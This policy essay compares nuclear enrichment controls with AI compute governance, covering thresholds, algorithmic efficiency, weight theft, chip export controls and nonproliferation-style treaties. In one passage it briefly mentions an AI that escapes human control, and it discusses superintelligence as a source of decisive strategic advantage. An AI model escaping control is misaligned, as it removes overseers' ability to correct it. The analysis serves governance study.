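| What the rule measures | Effect of better machines (centrifuges or chips) | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, floor area or money | Becomes too lax | Becomes too lax |
| Separative work | Still corresponds to the same amount of material | No equivalent |
| Training compute | Still corresponds to the same capability | Becomes too lax |
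| The product (enriched uranium or a tested ability) | Still valid | Still valid |

A separative work unit (SWU) measures the same work in a centrifuge plant as in older plants, so an inspector who knows a plant's capacity can still work out how many bombs' worth of uranium it could make. Training compute is the nearest equivalent in AI because it measures work regardless of the chip. It is as dependable as separative work when chips improve, but less so when algorithms improve, because a model then needs less compute to reach the same capability. Inspectors can use either measure only if they can find the plant or data center, which gets harder as the equipment gets smaller.

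The most advanced AI projects are becoming easier to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency backed by an agreement to control chips. One of its illustrations shows a 960-megawatt data center campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, with a caption describing both as detectable. 960 megawatts is more than three times the power that all of Oak Ridge drew in its peak month of the war.

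But watching such a site helps a government find out who will develop the next capability, not who can already reproduce an older one. Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. She argues that export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips but are useless for stopping someone from putting eight in a basement. The fixed capability matters most for nuclear weapons, because a bomb built to a 1945 design is still deadly.

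### How clear is the threshold?

Physicists can calculate and check the critical mass of a bare uranium-235 sphere from measured constants, but no one can calculate how much compute would produce a model that helps a novice hack a power grid, so testers have to look for that ability in the finished model. Experts disagree about HALEU only over a narrow range of enrichment, while for AI they disagree about whether there is a threshold at all.

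In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, defense researchers Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a country has them at all, and that even the oldest design has enormous political effects. They argue that the value of AI, like that of most technologies, rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes such a possibility, in which the first country to build a superintelligence could overwhelm any enemy's defenses.

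Huang and Patel's argument about uranium was partly about the same question. Huang called the comparison "a lousy analogy". He said China already had enough compute to reach any threshold that worried Patel, so withholding Nvidia's chips would hurt American industry without preventing the danger. Patel replied that any additional compute would help China train better models and run more copies of them, and that he was not claiming there was a key threshold.

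The parallel with enrichment fits misuse of AI better than it fits competition between the United States and China. Patel, who made the uranium comparison, denied that there was a threshold. Huang argued as though there was one, even though he rejected the comparison. A threshold makes sense for misuse, because a model either can or cannot do the work for a particular attack at an affordable price. Patel is right about competition between the two countries, where more compute helps at every level.

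Even for misuse, defenders can raise the threshold. A better-protected browser, for example, would take a more capable attacker to compromise. Defenders can protect against a nuclear attack in various ways, but they cannot increase the critical mass of uranium.

### A few large jumps or steady progress

The cost of enrichment has dropped sharply twice since 1943, first when diffusion replaced electromagnetic separation and then when the centrifuge replaced diffusion. Lasers may bring a third drop. Engineers improved the machines between these changes, but governments usually had years to respond to a new method. In 1960 they agreed to keep centrifuge research secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

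Regulators may have less time with AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would match the centrifuge's fiftyfold saving in about three and a half years. At 1.6-fold a year, the slower rate measured on small models, they would take just over eight years. Sastry and colleagues cite the observation that nuclear controls developed over decades, in response to international crises. If lawmakers take that long to regulate AI, the estimates they rely on could go out of date several times.

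Steady progress is easier to plan for. American officials had little reason to expect a cheap centrifuge before Zippe described his work, whereas a regulator who knows that AI costs are falling can schedule regular reviews. The regulator still needs a reliable estimate of the rate, which does not yet exist, and an invention as important as the Transformer could make costs fall faster than the schedule assumes.

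### Uranium gets used up, but models can be copied

Ten bombs take ten times as much enriched uranium as one. Cheaper machines reduce the cost of each batch, but somebody still has to produce it. Once a developer has trained a model, however, copying the weights costs almost nothing. A thief could copy the weights from a $100 million training run, and the owner would still have them.

Information about nuclear weapons can also be copied, but Pakistan's engineers still needed about six years to turn Khan's stolen designs into a working centrifuge. Stealing weights saves much more time than stealing a centrifuge design, because the weights are the finished product. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing weights. They think someone with moderate machine-learning skills could use published weights to avoid the large computing costs of training.

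In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) add that outsiders can usually spot large transfers of nuclear equipment. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across borders unnoticed, whereas nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it openly.

Every running copy of a model still needs chips. Patel told Huang that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. Restricting an attacker's supply of chips could therefore limit the scale of an attack even after the weights have spread, though it would do little against an attack that needs only a few copies.

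### What stays difficult when the cost falls

A government with cheap centrifuges still needs natural uranium. Ord writes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War, but that low-grade ore was too abundant for that control to last. The government must also turn the enriched uranium into a weapon, which analysts expected to take Iran at least several months.

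A country also has to want a weapon and manage the project competently. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons because the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. This agrees with Kemp's view that governments should address the reasons countries want weapons, and with Hymans's evidence that price was not the main obstacle for countries that tried to build them.

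These obstacles may be weaker for AI. Someone who downloads a model does not need to keep a staff motivated, and an attack on a browser does not require a government decision. If enough people can use a capability, a few will probably want to misuse it. Businesses also want the same models for ordinary work, so most of the world is unlikely to choose to do without them.

Chips are probably the strongest remaining obstacle to training a model. Horowitz and Kahn note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Sastry and colleagues point out that production of nuclear equipment is less concentrated, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of civilian product that nuclear suppliers restrict because it could be used in weapons. But chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not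 radioactive.

Horowitz and Kahn do not think this makes chips comparable to enriched uranium. They cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up in making their own. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium are "excludable", meaning that suppliers can keep others from getting them, and no input to AI is excludable in the same way.

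The contrast between enrichment and AI is less sharp than has been suggested. In the long run, countries could not be kept from getting natural uranium either. Enriched uranium remained scarce because enrichment machines were hard to make, but they became easier to make in the 1970s and 1980s. Controls on chips could similarly work for some years and then weaken.

Huang thinks the chip controls have already failed. He told Patel that China has plenty of energy, so it could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that its researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and thought the next few years were critical. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but his point about algorithms is sound. As algorithms improve, a fixed supply of chips can produce more capable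 models, so controls that only limit the supply will eventually fail to prevent any given level of capability.

Developers also need good data, engineers who know how to use it and, for many harmful projects, skills unrelated to computing. Not knowing the leading companies' private methods hinders newcomers, much as a lack of tacit knowledge hindered centrifuge programs. But once a developer publishes a model, other people benefit from the methods behind it without learning them.

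### Nonproliferation as a model for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies nuclear strategy to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes its three parts. First, countries would deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to attack the computing infrastructure it requires, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Second, the United States would use AI to become more competitive. Third, it would keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

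Frontier data centers are large and easy to find, which helps deterrence. But much of Iran's expertise survived the bombing of its plants, and destroying a data center would similarly leave the researchers alive and any copied weights intact.

Keeping AI from rogue actors is harder. Under the plan Toner summarizes, governments would track advanced chips, companies would secure the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful for attacks. She supports some of these measures but thinks they cannot work indefinitely, because the compute needed for a given capability soon falls so low that enforcement would be both ineffective and invasive.

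Toner wants governments and companies to strengthen their defenses during the "adaptation buffer", her term for what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. For biological threats, she suggests measures such as monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. She accepts that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly and does not expect it to help against an AI that escapes human control.

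Supporters of nuclear-style controls argue that the nuclear system has worked reasonably well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as one of the two strongest precedents for binding AI rules, alongside the chemical weapons treaty. Sastry and colleagues find it encouraging that inspections, export controls and careful accounting have helped keep the number of nuclear states low. They acknowledge that some AI capabilities will spread anyway, and suggest that compute controls may affect when they spread rather than whether they do.

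Klyman and Piliero are right to object that AI lacks a hard line between peaceful and military uses, since the same system might help design a medicine or a neurotoxin. But they overstate how clear that line is for nuclear technology. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel does two-thirds of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium. The United States has recognized this problem in its agreements with nearly 50 countries. According to Klyman and Piliero, these countries can run reactors on supplied fuel but agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

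An equivalent AI agreement would give countries access to models or chips if they accepted limits on training. Hatz describes a similar proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Such an agreement would lose much of its appeal once a country could download a comparable model without joining.

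Critics recommend different alternatives. Klyman and Piliero favor agreements on behavior, such as a joint American and Chinese promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Such a promise would not go out of date when models became cheaper, but it would not bind a criminal or terrorist group. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to strengthen existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation. That could work well for companies selling AI products, but someone running a downloaded model at home could ignore the regulators.

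Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can help researchers see why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.
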